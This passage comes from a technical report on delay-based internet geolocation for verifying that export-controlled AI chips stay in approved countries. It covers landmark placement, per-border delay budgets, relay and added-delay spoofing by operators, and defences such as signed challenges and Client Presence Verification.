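| 22 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
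| 37 | 25% | 85% | 15% |
| 450 | 45% | 95% | 5% |

The 1,000 km limit rejected all the false claims that another 206 devices, located in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico, were in the mainland United States. Raising the limit to 1,500 km cut false rejections to 2% with 450 landmarks, but a tenth of the false claims then passed.

A 1,000 km limit is too loose near a border. A GPU in Qingdao that was reported to be in Seoul, about 600 km away, could pass with an uncertainty of 600 km. The limit would have to be lower there, so more GPUs with correctly reported locations would fail.

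In Sheng and colleagues' tests with 450 landmarks, the fitted curve located 95% of honest machines with an uncertainty under 1,000 km, compared with about 85% for the straight line used in constraint-based geolocation and 67% for the plain fibre-speed bound. The fibre-speed bound is safer, but it left a third of honest machines with an uncertainty of more than 1,000 km, even in a country with good networks. Response times could still have shown that many of these machines weren't in China, which is easier than locating them to within 1,000 km.

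The system tolerates dishonest landmarks by ignoring the smallest values of R in each direction, which may be faked. In theory this works for any share of dishonest landmarks the designer plans for. In the tests, though, nine of the 450 landmarks (2%) were enough to produce an error rate of 12%. The smallest values usually come from the closest landmarks, so the system discarded its best measurements. VerLoc did better in simulation, where up to about 20% of the servers could cheat before the results for honest servers got worse.

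IAPS relies heavily on these two papers in its outline of a location system for AI chips. Its figure for median error, under 100 km, is correct for VerLoc's live test, and it is also right that Sheng and colleagues used 20 packets. It also credits them with a calibration curve that about 95% of the data points fall below, but the March 2024 version of *BFT-PoLoc* has no such curve. The paper's basic method sets the curve by the greatest distances observed, so no calibration point is above it. A second method, for landmarks that may give false reports, discards a chosen share of the most extreme points and then raises the curve by a safety factor. IAPS's description would roughly fit the second method if the share were 5% and there were no safety factor.

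IAPS's claim that the American test achieved similar precision to the European one is hard to support. Fewer than half the American machines had an uncertainty under 100 km, and uncertainty and median error measure different things.

### What a median error leaves out

A median error of 60 km means that half the machines were more than 60 km from their estimated positions, but it doesn't show how much more. If a regulator checked 10,000 GPUs with a system as accurate as VerLoc, about 5,000 would be more than 60 km from where the system put them, and some would be hundreds of kilometres away. Errors of that size could make a GPU in Gdansk appear to be in Russia, even if its operator wasn't spoofing its location.

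IAPS suggests comparing measurements of the same GPU over hours or days before accusing anyone, which removes the effects of congestion. Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the GPU's traffic always goes through another country, because the detour makes the GPU look just as far away each time.

The published figures also describe different things:

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Where, and on which machines |
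|---|---|---|---|
| Gueye and colleagues | Under 25 km and under 100 km | Median error of the best guess | Western Europe and the United States, honest machines |
| Kohls and Diaz | 103 km | Median error of the best guess | Europe, simulated honest servers |
| Kohls and Diaz | 60 km | Median error of the best guess | Europe, real servers, presumably honest |
| Sheng and colleagues | Under 100 km for 45%, under 1,000 km for 95% | Greatest possible distance from the claimed location | United States, honest machines and 450 landmarks |
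| Alpay and Alpay | 44 km and 270 km | Distance between the estimated and claimed locations | One B200 and one V100, both rented |

None of these figures is the worst-case error when an operator is trying to cheat. *Internet Location Verification* says that most research on locating machines aims for greater accuracy and overlooks dishonest machines. A method can have a low median error and still be easy to fool, because it may depend on assumptions about routes that the operator controls.

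### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies don't show that timing has become more accurate. The B200 and V100 results in the table come from Alpay and Alpay's 2026 study. Their errors are within the range Kohls and Diaz found five years earlier, and two machines are too few to reveal a trend. The V100, an older Nvidia GPU, did worse mainly because the nearest measuring device placed it within a disc with a radius of 298 km, compared with 79 km for the B200. IAPS cites a 2023 method with a median error below 10 km, but it requires excellent landmark coverage.

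*RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026), one of the largest new studies, uses internet delays and the speed of light to test whether the locations in four commercial databases are possible. It covers more than 2.6 billion measurements of over five million IP addresses, taken in the first half of 2026. A verifier checks an operator's claimed location in a similar way, but also needs the chip to sign its responses.

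*Lost in the Prefix* (2026) tests the same four databases at 37,302 known locations in 175 countries. RIPE Atlas devices are concentrated in North America and Europe, so the study adds data from UNICEF's project measuring school internet connections. Timing research is also concentrated in these regions. VerLoc's main results come from Europe and those of *BFT-PoLoc* from the United States, while the smuggling cases mostly involve Southeast Asia.

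### The 50-mile claim

CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says in *The Chip Security Act* that timing can find a chip's approximate location "within ~50 miles" (about 80 km). This is reasonable as a typical result but wrong as a guarantee. The organisation doesn't say which it means, but it later describes the method as verifying that a chip "remains within a 50-mile radius", which sounds like a guarantee.

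VerLoc's live test had a median error of 60 km, so more than half of those European servers were within 50 miles (about 80 km) of their estimated positions. Alpay and Alpay's B200 was also within that limit, and so was its disc, narrowly, at 79 km. Their V100 was outside the limit, as were more than half the American machines in the *BFT-PoLoc* test if the limit applies to uncertainty.

Guaranteeing that a machine is within 80 km would also require a reply within 0.8 ms if signals are assumed to travel at fibre speed, or 0.53 ms at vacuum speed. That time would have to include any delay from the network, the host computer and the GPU's signature calculation, unless the verifier knew how much to subtract. The servers in these studies answered ordinary pings and had no signature to calculate, so their results don't show whether a GPU could reply that quickly.

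Ruling out China as the location of a GPU in Johor, Malaysia, requires far less precision than fifty miles. Fifty-mile precision would be useful in Gdansk, which is near the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, but only if the error were guaranteed never to exceed that distance.

### Adding the GPU's response time

A GPU's response time adds to the delay from path inflation, and which of the two matters more depends largely on how far away the landmark is. With the median ratio of about 2.1, the network adds roughly 1.13 km to the bound for every kilometre between the landmark and the GPU. Each millisecond of response time that the verifier can't subtract adds 100 km, however close the landmark is. The two are equal at these distances:

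| Distance to the landmark | Added to the fibre-speed bound by path inflation | Response time that would add as much |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 34 km | 0.3 ms |
| 300 km | 340 km | 3.4 ms |
| 1,000 km | 1,130 km | 11.3 ms |
| 2,000 km | 2,270 km | 22.7 ms |

The GPU is therefore likely to be the main source of error when the landmark is nearby, and the network when it is far away. The figures for short distances probably understate the network error, because a small detour can multiply the length of a short route. Kohls and Diaz found that delays were noisier over short distances.

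*EnclaveX* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how long a Hopper GPU's attestation takes. In 100 attestations of a server with an H200 and an Intel processor, the average time was 1.16 seconds, with a standard deviation of 31 ms. Even if a verifier subtracted the average, a typical variation of 31 ms would shift the estimated distance by 3,100 km in either direction. Path inflation would add that much only if the landmark were about 2,800 km away.

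Those times include the Intel processor's evidence and the wait for the verifier's result, so the GPU's own signing time may be much shorter and vary less.

Variation in the GPU's response time also makes it harder to get one fast reply. If the GPU answers within a millisecond of its best time in one reply out of ten, and the network is independently quiet half the time, one reply in 20 is fast in both respects. The chance of getting at least one such reply in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, compared with 88% if the network were always quiet. Reaching 99% takes about 90 attempts.

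Calibration could account for the GPU's delay too. Kohls and Diaz considered having servers add a short cryptographic calculation to each reply, and noted that the delay model could include the calculation time if it was steady, but that variation would reduce accuracy. A verifier could time replies from GPUs whose locations it knows and fit its line to those times. The signing time would then become part of b, the delay that doesn't depend on distance. The verifier would still be subtracting an assumed signing time, with the usual risk that some GPU signs faster than the ones used for calibration.

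Timing can show that a GPU in Johor is not in Hainan even if its traffic takes an indirect route and it signs slowly. Suppose a provider sends traffic for Singapore through Kuala Lumpur, which makes the path 20 times longer, about 600 km instead of 30 km. The round trip then takes 6 ms instead of 0.3 ms. That still leaves the GPU about 7 ms to sign before the total reaches 13.1 ms, the minimum round-trip time to Hainan at the speed of light in a vacuum.

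## Placing landmarks to tell one country from another

The GPU in Johor has several milliseconds to sign its reply because the nearest part of China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chip industry, is only about 130 km from the Chinese coast, so a reply that took 2 ms there would not rule China out. The verifier therefore needs to place at least one landmark close enough to each approved data center that the disc drawn from an honest reply stays out of restricted territory.

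### The coverage condition

Four quantities decide whether a landmark covers a data center:

- a, the straight-line distance from the landmark to the GPU, in kilometres
- k, the path inflation, expressed as the real network delay divided by the delay over straight fibre
- P, the response time in milliseconds, less anything the verifier can safely subtract
- D, the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted point, in kilometres

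An honest reply spends ka/100 ms on the network and P ms in the host and the GPU. At fibre speed each millisecond adds 100 km to the radius, so the landmark covers the data center if

ka + 100P < D

At vacuum speed each millisecond adds 150 km, and the condition becomes

1.5ka + 150P < D

Brass and Aarne give a shorter version, in which a location is "in-coverage" if the nearest restricted place is farther away than the distance bound. This works if the location is the landmark's, but it isn't strict enough if the location is the data center's. The bound is measured from the landmark, which may be closer to the border than the data center is.

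The side of the GPU the landmark is on therefore matters. Suppose the GPU in Hsinchu takes 0.5 ms to answer and k is 2.1, the median ratio from the earlier measurements. A landmark directly between the GPU and the Chinese coast must be within about 26 km of the GPU. One directly on the opposite side of the GPU can be up to about 73 km away, because it is also farther from China. IAPS's outline calls for more landmarks near restricted borders, which is right as long as they are close to the data centers and, where possible, on the side away from the border.

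### The Japan and China case

Brass and Aarne illustrated the condition with two hypothetical chips. A Japanese company buys both, installs one in central Tokyo, and resells the other to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, since the example assumes there is none in Tokyo. For the delays, Brass and Aarne used real average ping times between data centers from WonderNetwork, a company that measures connections between cities. They multiplied the one-way time by 200 km per millisecond:

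| Chip | Average one-way time to Osaka | Radius at fibre speed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | Implausible that it is in China |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | China can't be ruled out, so investigate |

The verdicts are correct, but the first is only narrowly so. The part of China nearest to Osaka is the corner of Jilin province where China, Russia and North Korea meet, roughly 960 km away, and the disc misses it by less than 30 km. The pings came from ordinary servers, which did not sign their responses. If a GPU had taken just 0.3 ms to sign its response, the disc would have crossed the border.

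The disc also covers part of North Korea's east coast. Brass and Aarne mention this in a footnote and reasonably dismiss it, because North Korea is so cut off from the internet that a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 ms. They don't mention Russia, whose coast near Nakhodka is about 910 km from Osaka and so just inside the disc.

At vacuum speed, the radius for the Tokyo chip grows to 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai. The Osaka landmark therefore works only if the verifier assumes fibre speed. Using the fastest reply instead of the average would shrink the disc a little, but a landmark in Tokyo would shrink it far more. If the network round trip within the city took 1 ms, the radius at vacuum speed would be 150 km plus an allowance for the chip's response time. The nearest part of China is about 1,080 km from Tokyo.

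### Which countries count as restricted

US rules set more than one boundary for restricted territory. The strictest controls apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the Commerce Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group consists of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to a TechCrunch count in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). China includes Hong Kong for export purposes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

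About 40 countries already needed a licence before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). On 19 November a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities.

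A Malaysian company with a licence for GPUs in Johor could need another licence to move them to Singapore, while an American company might not. The strait between Johor and Singapore is about a kilometre wide, and a signal in fibre covers that distance and back in 10 microseconds. No plausible response time is steady enough to reveal so small a difference, so the verifier would need inspections to detect the move.

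In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China. An H200 may therefore be in Shenzhen legally, while a B200 may not, so the verifier has to know each GPU's model and licence to determine which territory the disc must avoid.

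The budgets below count only D:5 countries, those under a US arms embargo, as restricted. This definition is the closest to the purpose of the anti-smuggling test. Even this definition changes the Singapore example, because D:5 also includes Myanmar, whose southern tip is only about 1,130 km from Singapore, compared with 1,970 km for Hainan. If the verifier must rule out Myanmar too, the budget falls to 11.3 ms at fibre speed and 7.5 ms at vacuum speed.

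### Delay budgets at different borders

Each row assumes a landmark in the same city as the GPU. The straight-line distances from the city center are approximate and ignore small offshore islands. A response time fits if, excluding network delay, it is shorter than the budget.

| City | Nearest restricted territory | Distance | Budget at fibre speed | Budget at vacuum speed | Does 1 ms fit? | Does 10 ms fit? | Does 100 ms fit? |
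|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | China (Jilin) | 1,080 km | 10.8 ms | 7.2 ms | Yes | Only at fibre speed | No |
| Tokyo | Russia (near Nakhodka) | 970 km | 9.7 ms | 6.5 ms | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul | China (mouth of the Yalu) | 350 km | 3.5 ms | 2.3 ms | Yes | No | No |
| Almaty | China (Xinjiang) | 240 km | 2.4 ms | 1.6 ms | Yes | No | No |
| Abu Dhabi | Iran (mainland) | 230 km | 2.3 ms | 1.5 ms | Yes | No | No |
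| Hanoi | China (Guangxi) | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms | Only at fibre speed | No | No |
| Hsinchu | China (Fujian) | 130 km | 1.3 ms | 0.9 ms | Only at fibre speed | No | No |
| Seoul | North Korea | 40 km | 0.4 ms | 0.3 ms | No | No | No |

If a GPU took 100 ms to respond, the nearest restricted border would have to be 10,000 km away. Timing a GPU that slow is useful only if the verifier can subtract nearly all of the delay.

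With a 10 ms reply, a verifier can rule out China in Tokyo, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, with 0.8 ms left for network delay. Everywhere else in the table, the verifier needs either a safe subtraction or one of the faster replies that probably require new firmware. With a 1 ms reply, the verifier can rule out China in most of the cities, but in Hsinchu only 0.3 ms is left for network delay. At the median path inflation, the landmark there must be within about 14 km of the GPU, or closer if it is on the side facing China.

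Chinese territory comes within about 350 km of Seoul, at the mouth of the Yalu river on the other side of North Korea. The usual figure for South Korea, 600 km from Seoul to Qingdao, therefore overstates the margin for error in telling the two countries apart. North Korea itself is so close that it leaves almost no margin, but a verifier might reasonably ignore it, as Brass and Aarne did for Osaka, because nobody in North Korea could easily run GPUs that answer over the public internet.

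The Chinese territory nearest Almaty is a high mountain range, and the nearest sizeable Chinese city, Yining, is about 360 km away. A verifier that had to rule out only places with enough power and fibre for a data center would have 3.6 ms at fibre speed instead of 2.4 ms. This gives honest operators more time to respond, but the result then depends on the verifier knowing where data centers could exist, and someone would have to keep that knowledge up to date.

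Islands may matter in the Gulf. Iran's Sirri Island is about 160 km from Abu Dhabi, and counting it would reduce the round-trip budget to 1.6 ms at fibre speed and 1.1 ms at vacuum speed.

### Shortening the network path

A landmark in the same city as the data center can still be far from it on the network. If both are in Hsinchu but use different providers that exchange traffic only in Taipei, about 65 km away, each message between them travels at least 130 km. That detour alone uses up the whole budget. Using a landmark on the data center's own provider avoids the detour, as does a direct connection between the two networks.

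The verifier can't infer these routes from a map. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. They suggest measuring the delays to possible landmark sites before choosing any.

IAPS's outline recommends renting servers from cloud companies to save money, which can conflict with its advice to avoid private backbones. In Tokyo, a rented cloud server is probably good enough, because a few extra milliseconds would still leave enough time for a fast GPU to respond. In Hsinchu or Hanoi, the verifier would do better to pay for a server in a building where several local providers connect.

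Petrie and colleagues suggest that GPUs with an added secure processor could also act as landmarks, by timing neighbouring GPUs and signing the results. If an inspector had confirmed one such chip's location, its timings could show that the other chips in the building were nearby. If the chip's own location came from timing, the uncertainties would add up. For example, if timing placed the chip within 100 km of a landmark and a neighbour within 50 km of the chip, the neighbour could be up to 150 km from the landmark.

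The trusted chip would need a reliable clock, and its neighbours' response time would still affect the measurement. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have no documented feature for timing one another, so this idea is for later hardware. Petrie and colleagues also describe chips proving that they are all connected in one cluster, which would let an operator show that nobody had removed part of a shipment.

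### How many landmarks are enough?

Because the operator declares where each GPU is, the verifier can choose landmarks for a known list of buildings:

1. List the approved data centers and the possible landmark sites around them, with the distance from each site to the nearest restricted point.
2. Put a test machine in each data center and have it exchange messages with every nearby site, at busy times as well as quiet ones.
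3. Add the response time of the slowest GPU model in the data center, convert the total into a radius, and record which sites cover it.
4. Choose the smallest group of sites that covers every data center, preferably twice, so that one broken landmark doesn't make honest GPUs fail.

Brass and Aarne thought several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world. They expected several to be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from China and Russia. They thought East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe would need one for each major city or subregion. The estimate looks low if it must account for every D:5 country, since the group has long included Cuba, about 300 km from Miami, and several African countries.

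In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues (2024) studied a harder version of the problem, in which the machines could be anywhere. They wanted to check whether 559 commercial VPN servers were in the countries their owners claimed, since the owners have an incentive to exaggerate how many countries they operate in. As landmarks, they used 780 anchors, the better-equipped devices in the RIPE Atlas network.

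Their test divides the distance to the nearest border of the claimed country by each ping's travel time, which gives the slowest speed at which the ping could have reached that country. If that speed is above 153 km per millisecond, the fastest they had measured between two landmarks, the test rejects the claim.

Cho and colleagues then repeated the test with smaller groups of landmarks and counted how often the verdict matched the one from all 780:

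| How they chose the landmarks | Number | Same verdict as all 780 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14 | 90% |
| At random | 50 | 95% |
| At random | 180 | 97.5% |
| One in each country | 96 | 93.9% |
| One in each city | 481 | 99.6% |
| 100 at random, then others chosen for variety | About 250 (32%) | 100% |

The last method chose each new landmark to be far from those already in the group and on a different network. Choosing 96 landmarks at random gave 96.3%. Choosing one per country did worse, probably because large countries need several. Choosing for variety alone could match the full group, but only with at least 70% of the landmarks.

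These percentages measure how often a smaller group of landmarks gave the same result as all 780, not how often that result was correct. A false claim that passed with both groups would count as agreement. Removing landmarks can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, so every disagreement was a claim that failed with the full group but passed with the smaller one.

The test also accepts any claim it can't disprove, so a smuggled GPU could pass by answering slowly. An export-control verifier needs a reply fast enough to rule out restricted territory, and one landmark in the right city is more useful for that than 250 spread around the world.

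Two of Cho and colleagues' other findings do apply here. First, the fastest round-trip times between anchors hardly changed from hour to hour over one day, with correlations of at least 99.5%. Long routes usually stay stable for hours or a few days, so a verifier could calibrate its landmarks daily. Second, the existing anchors are badly placed for export controls. Europe had 438, compared with 122 in all of Asia and 18 in Africa, so a verifier that relied on public measuring devices would have its worst coverage in the regions that matter most.

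### A landmark inside the data center

Putting the landmark in the same building as the GPUs removes almost all of the network delay. Compared with a landmark 10 km away, this shrinks the radius by about 21 km if path inflation is 2.1. That corresponds to 0.2 ms of response time, which could decide whether a GPU passes in Hsinchu but makes no practical difference in Tokyo.

A timed reply doesn't prove that the GPU is in a particular building. To show that it was within 200 metres, the landmark would have to receive a reply within 2 microseconds, far less time than the GPU and its host take to respond. Petrie and colleagues say that a very close landmark could make the measurement very precise, but only if the response time is very short or varies very little.

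The drawback of putting a landmark in the same building as the GPUs is that the operator controls the building. If someone moved the landmark to China together with the GPUs, the timings between them would not change. The verifier would therefore have to check the landmark's position, either by timing it from landmarks outside the building or by sending inspectors. Timing a landmark is easier than timing a GPU because an ordinary server signs quickly.

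The operator might also tamper with the landmark where it is installed. Brass and Aarne recommend locked cages and servers that can run only the programs they need, and warn that anyone who can physically reach a landmark has more ways to attack it. They point out that placing landmarks close to every data center increases this risk and the cost.

A landmark is usually better placed in a building across town, owned by someone other than the data center's operator, than inside the data center. This adds a few tenths of a millisecond of delay but keeps the operator from controlling the landmark. Placing one inside the data center is worthwhile mainly near a border, where that delay matters, and only if the GPU responds in about a millisecond or less.

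Where even that isn't enough, the verifier needs other evidence. IAPS's outline suggests adding authenticated satellite positioning, such as the signed signals of Europe's Galileo system, for data centers near restricted borders. The operator would have to install an antenna, and Brass and Aarne caution that recorded signals might fool even protected satellite systems. Avellar and Grunewald propose asking the operator to send a few randomly chosen GPUs to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This works regardless of the GPU's response time. They argue that it would cause little disruption because data centers already replace faulty GPUs. In one study of 1,056 GPUs, the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year.

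### What a network would cost

In 2024, Brass and Aarne put the cost of the whole system at under $1 million for several years. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald gave the same figure for the firmware alone and added $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. They credit both figures to Brass and Aarne, whose report doesn't include the annual cost. The annual range matches the later IAPS estimate for 100 to 500 servers.

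Brass and Aarne based their total on what they called extremely tentative calculations, in which each server costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 36 landmarks would cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years, which is consistent with their total. The later estimate is based on more servers at about $25,000 a year each, roughly four to twelve times the earlier running cost.

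The higher figure is more believable for difficult borders, where a landmark needs a well-connected building and good physical protection. Many landmarks could be much cheaper, because a rented server is enough in a place like Tokyo. Neither estimate separates out the cost of inspecting the landmarks or investigating GPUs that respond too slowly.

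## How far added delay and relays can mislead the verifier

A dishonest operator can delay replies or relay each challenge to a GPU in another country. How far this misleads the verifier depends on how it uses the timings, and most of all on the slowest reply it accepts.

### Added delay against a distance bound

Added delay only enlarges the disc that a distance bound draws around the landmark. If a GPU in Johor could answer a landmark in Singapore in 8 ms and the operator holds the reply for another 20 ms, the radius at fibre speed grows from 800 to 2,800 km. The larger disc includes part of China, so the operator can no longer use the response to prove that the GPU is outside China.

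IAPS therefore suggests a hard limit on reply times, beyond which the verifier can't rule out that the GPU is in a restricted place.

Whether added delay misleads the verifier depends on what the verifier checks. Suppose an operator registers a chip in Gdansk but runs it in Kaliningrad, about 100 km away. With a little added delay, the area of possible locations includes both cities. The verifier will then accept the chip if it checks only that the area includes Gdansk, but not if it requires the area to exclude Kaliningrad.

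### Moving a location estimate

A location estimate is easier to distort, because the method picks a most likely place no matter how slow the replies are. For example, constraint-based geolocation takes the centre of the area where the landmarks' discs overlap, so an operator can shift the result by delaying its replies to some landmarks more than others.

In *Dude, where's that IP?* (2010), Gill, Ganjali and colleagues measured how well a machine can fake its location by adding delay. They used real delays between 50 computers on PlanetLab, a worldwide research network, and treated each computer in turn as the dishonest machine and the other 49 as landmarks. Each computer tried to appear at 50 false locations, 40 at American universities and 10 outside North America, making 2,500 attempts. The simulated operator knew where the landmarks were and could only add delay. In one version it assumed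 that traffic travels at the speed of light in fibre, and in the other it knew the line each landmark used to convert delays into distances.

| Moves within North America | Operator assumes fibre speed | Operator knows the landmarks' lines |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance between the false location and the result | 1,143 km | 671 km |
| Typical error for each kilometre of the attempted move | 0.7 km | 0.4 km |
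| Results within 45 degrees of the intended direction | 74% | 91% |
| Attempts that made a Canadian machine appear to be in the United States | 65% | 89% |

An operator with better information faked its location more accurately but was easier to catch, because it added more delay, which enlarged the overlapping area. When Gill and colleagues rejected any result with an area above one million square kilometres, they caught 64% of the attempts that assumed fibre speed and 83% of the better-informed ones.

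Short faked moves were harder to detect, and 74% of attempts to fake a move of less than 1,000 km went undetected. IAPS cites this figure as evidence that an operator can shift a chip's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a good chance of avoiding detection. But the figure includes undetected attempts that missed their target. When an operator assumed fibre speed and tried to fake a move of 1,000 km, the apparent location missed the target by a median of about 700 km.

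Every attempt to appear outside North America missed by at least 4,947 km. Added delay also can't make a machine in Europe appear to be among landmarks in North America, because its responses would have to reach all of them sooner. Gill and colleagues conclude that landmarks should be in the region where a dishonest operator would want the machine to appear. For AI chips, that means the approved countries.

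More elaborate methods, which also locate the routers along the route, are less secure. An operator with a large network can fake routers, and if the network has three or more widely separated entry points, the operator can in theory make a machine appear anywhere. A verifier that expects cheating should therefore be wary of using route data to improve its estimate.

### Signed replies prevent shortened delays

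The landmarks in these experiments used ordinary pings, which have a weakness that Gill and colleagues did not exploit. *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) showed that a dishonest machine can make a ping look faster than it was. Some ping programs rely on the machine to return the sending time unaltered. Others record the time themselves but accept a reply that the machine prepared before the request arrived, which is possible because the contents are easy to predict.

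They tested this with delay data from 144 PlanetLab computers. Of these, 122 served as landmarks and 51 as dishonest machines, with some doing both. Each dishonest machine tried 50 false locations, for a total of 2,550 attempts, half of which were moves of at least 7,600 km. Against constraint-based geolocation, two-thirds of the attempts ended within 1,700 km of the intended place, and more than 50 attempts ended within 100 km of it.

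The size of the overlapping area was also much less useful for detecting forged locations than before. A limit of two million square kilometres rejected 8% of honest machines and accepted 71% of forged locations.

These results do not apply to signed challenges, because a GPU can't sign a random number it hasn't received and the landmark uses its own clock for the sending time. Signatures also ensure that the measurement reaches the real machine and not a stand-in at the false location, something Gill and colleagues had to assume.

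An operator can still add delay to a signed reply. Abdou and colleagues also tested this, and found that an operator can move the estimate closer to its intended false location by assuming a realistic internet speed instead of the full speed of light in fibre. Against constraint-based geolocation, a quarter of the attempts that assumed a realistic speed put the estimate within 1,500 km of the intended location, while three-quarters of those that assumed fibre speed missed by more than 2,200 km. The 2010 study therefore understated what delay alone can do to an estimate, though these errors are still too large for an operator to choose a country reliably. Whatever speed the operator assumes, the attack does not affect a distance bound.

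### Client Presence Verification

Abdou's own remedy was Client Presence Verification (CPV), which checks a claimed location instead of estimating an unknown one. Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, in *CPV*, designed it for services such as online gambling and voting, where a user may want to appear to be somewhere else. Abdou and van Oorschot (2019), in *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet*, describe it together with a similar method for servers. The client in CPV corresponds to the GPU, and its three verifiers to landmarks:

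1. The client claims a location, and the system chooses three verifiers that form a triangle around it.
2. The verifiers, which keep their clocks synchronised, work out the delay to and from the client and use the smaller of the two.
3. They convert the delays into distances.
4. They check whether a client at those distances would be inside the triangle.

The last step can compare areas to test whether the client is inside the triangle. Lines from the client to the three corners form three smaller triangles. Their areas add up to the area of the large triangle if the client is inside, and to more if it is outside. Delaying every reply increases the measured distances and therefore the total area, so the client appears to be outside.

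Surrounding the claimed location with verifiers also defeats selective delay, at least when delays convert exactly into distances. If the client is somewhere else, at least one of the three verifiers is farther from the client than from the claimed location, and the client can't answer that verifier soon enough to appear to be there. IAPS doubts that a dense group of landmarks would reliably prevent selective delay. That seems too pessimistic if the landmarks surround the data center and the replies are signed, though a client with an unusually fast connection could still exploit errors in converting delays into distances.

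Using the smaller one-way delay helps when traffic takes different routes in each direction. If a message takes 3 ms to go out and 7 ms to come back, halving the round trip gives 5 ms, or 1,000 km at fibre speed, while the smaller delay gives 600 km. A GPU's response time would still be part of the measurement, because only a signed reply proves that the challenge arrived.

APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) explains that CPV does not fundamentally rely on the client's IP address and that its design accounts for VPNs and delay manipulation. But CPV needs suitably placed verifiers and a client that can exchange messages with them in real time. It is also vulnerable to a computer inside the triangle that is built specifically to defeat it and answers for clients elsewhere. In Abdou's doctoral thesis, *Internet Location Verification*, the defence is to make each client solve small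 computing puzzles, which limits how many clients one computer can answer for before the system detects this.

That is a reasonable defence against a commercial VPN with thousands of customers. An attestation key is a better defence against a smuggler, because a computer in Malaysia can't answer for even one GPU in China without forwarding the challenge to that GPU.

### How far away a relayed GPU can be

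In a relay, the distant GPU signs the right challenge with the right key, so its reply is genuine in every way except that it arrives late. Let T be the acceptance threshold, the slowest reply that the verifier accepts, and Tmin the fastest reply that an honest GPU gives from the approved site. If the operator moves the GPU d kilometres from that site and forwards the challenges, the round trip grows by at least 2d/v. The fastest relayed reply then takes Tmin + 2d/v, and it passes if

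Tmin + 2d/v ≤ T

which gives

d ≤ v(T − Tmin)/2

The difference T − Tmin is the slack, and the greatest d that satisfies the inequality is the hideable distance. Each millisecond of slack adds 100 km to the hideable distance over ordinary fibre, or 147 km over hollow-core fibre.

Rajaraman and colleagues use this formula in *5G CATS* but call it an empirical estimate, not a security guarantee. The verifier knows T and Tmin only from a limited number of measurements. The formula also assumes that the relay's travel time adds directly to the honest round trip and that every relayed reply is otherwise as fast as the fastest honest one.

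### A GPU licensed for Malaysia and running in southern China

Rajaraman and colleagues recount that on 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server company on an indictment that describes more than $300 million of servers going to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Suppose a GPU is licensed for Johor, Malaysia, but runs in Shenzhen, about 2,590 km away, and the operator keeps a computer in Johor to forward the challenges. The detour adds at least 25.9 ms over ordinary fibre. If the GPU were on the south coast of Hainan, about 1,950 km from Johor, the detour would add at least 19.5 ms.

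| Slack | Hideable distance over ordinary fibre | Hideable distance over hollow-core fibre | GPU in Hainan | GPU in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 294 km | Fails | Fails |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,470 km | Fails | Fails |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,350 km | Can pass | Can pass |

With 2 ms of slack, the operator could move the GPU to another part of Malaysia or to Singapore without the verifier noticing, but not to China. A slack of 10 ms still rules out China, by a margin of more than 900 km over ordinary fibre. At 50 ms, the test is useless for detecting a move to China, because a relay could hide a GPU almost anywhere in the country.

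A timing allowance of 2 ms is comfortably safe for Malaysia but too large for some other borders. A relay from Kaliningrad to Gdansk adds only about 1 ms, so the verifier would miss it.

### When a private line is faster than the ordinary route

The formula can understate how far away a relayed GPU can be, because the operator can use a faster route than the one on which the verifier measured Tmin. Suppose an honest GPU in Johor takes 5 ms to answer, and its traffic to Singapore goes through Kuala Lumpur, which takes another 6 ms, so Tmin is 11 ms. If the verifier sets T at 13 ms, the slack is 2 ms and the hideable distance appears to be 200 km.

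An operator with a direct private fibre from the landmark's building would avoid the 6 ms detour. After the GPU's 5 ms, it would have 8 ms of the 13 ms left for travel, enough to reach a GPU 800 km from the landmark. In general, if P is the shortest possible response time, the GPU can be up to

v(T − P)/2

from the landmark. This is the distance bound again, calculated for the slowest reply that the verifier accepts. In this example it still excludes China by more than 1,000 km.

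A distant landmark makes the problem much worse. Tokyo is about 5,300 km from Johor, so at the median path inflation of about 2.1, the network round trip for an honest reply would take 111 ms. In that time, a signal could travel 11,100 km each way over a straight private fibre, and China is only about 1,080 km from Tokyo. The verifier couldn't tell a GPU in Johor from one in China that delayed its replies to match, however steady the honest replies were.

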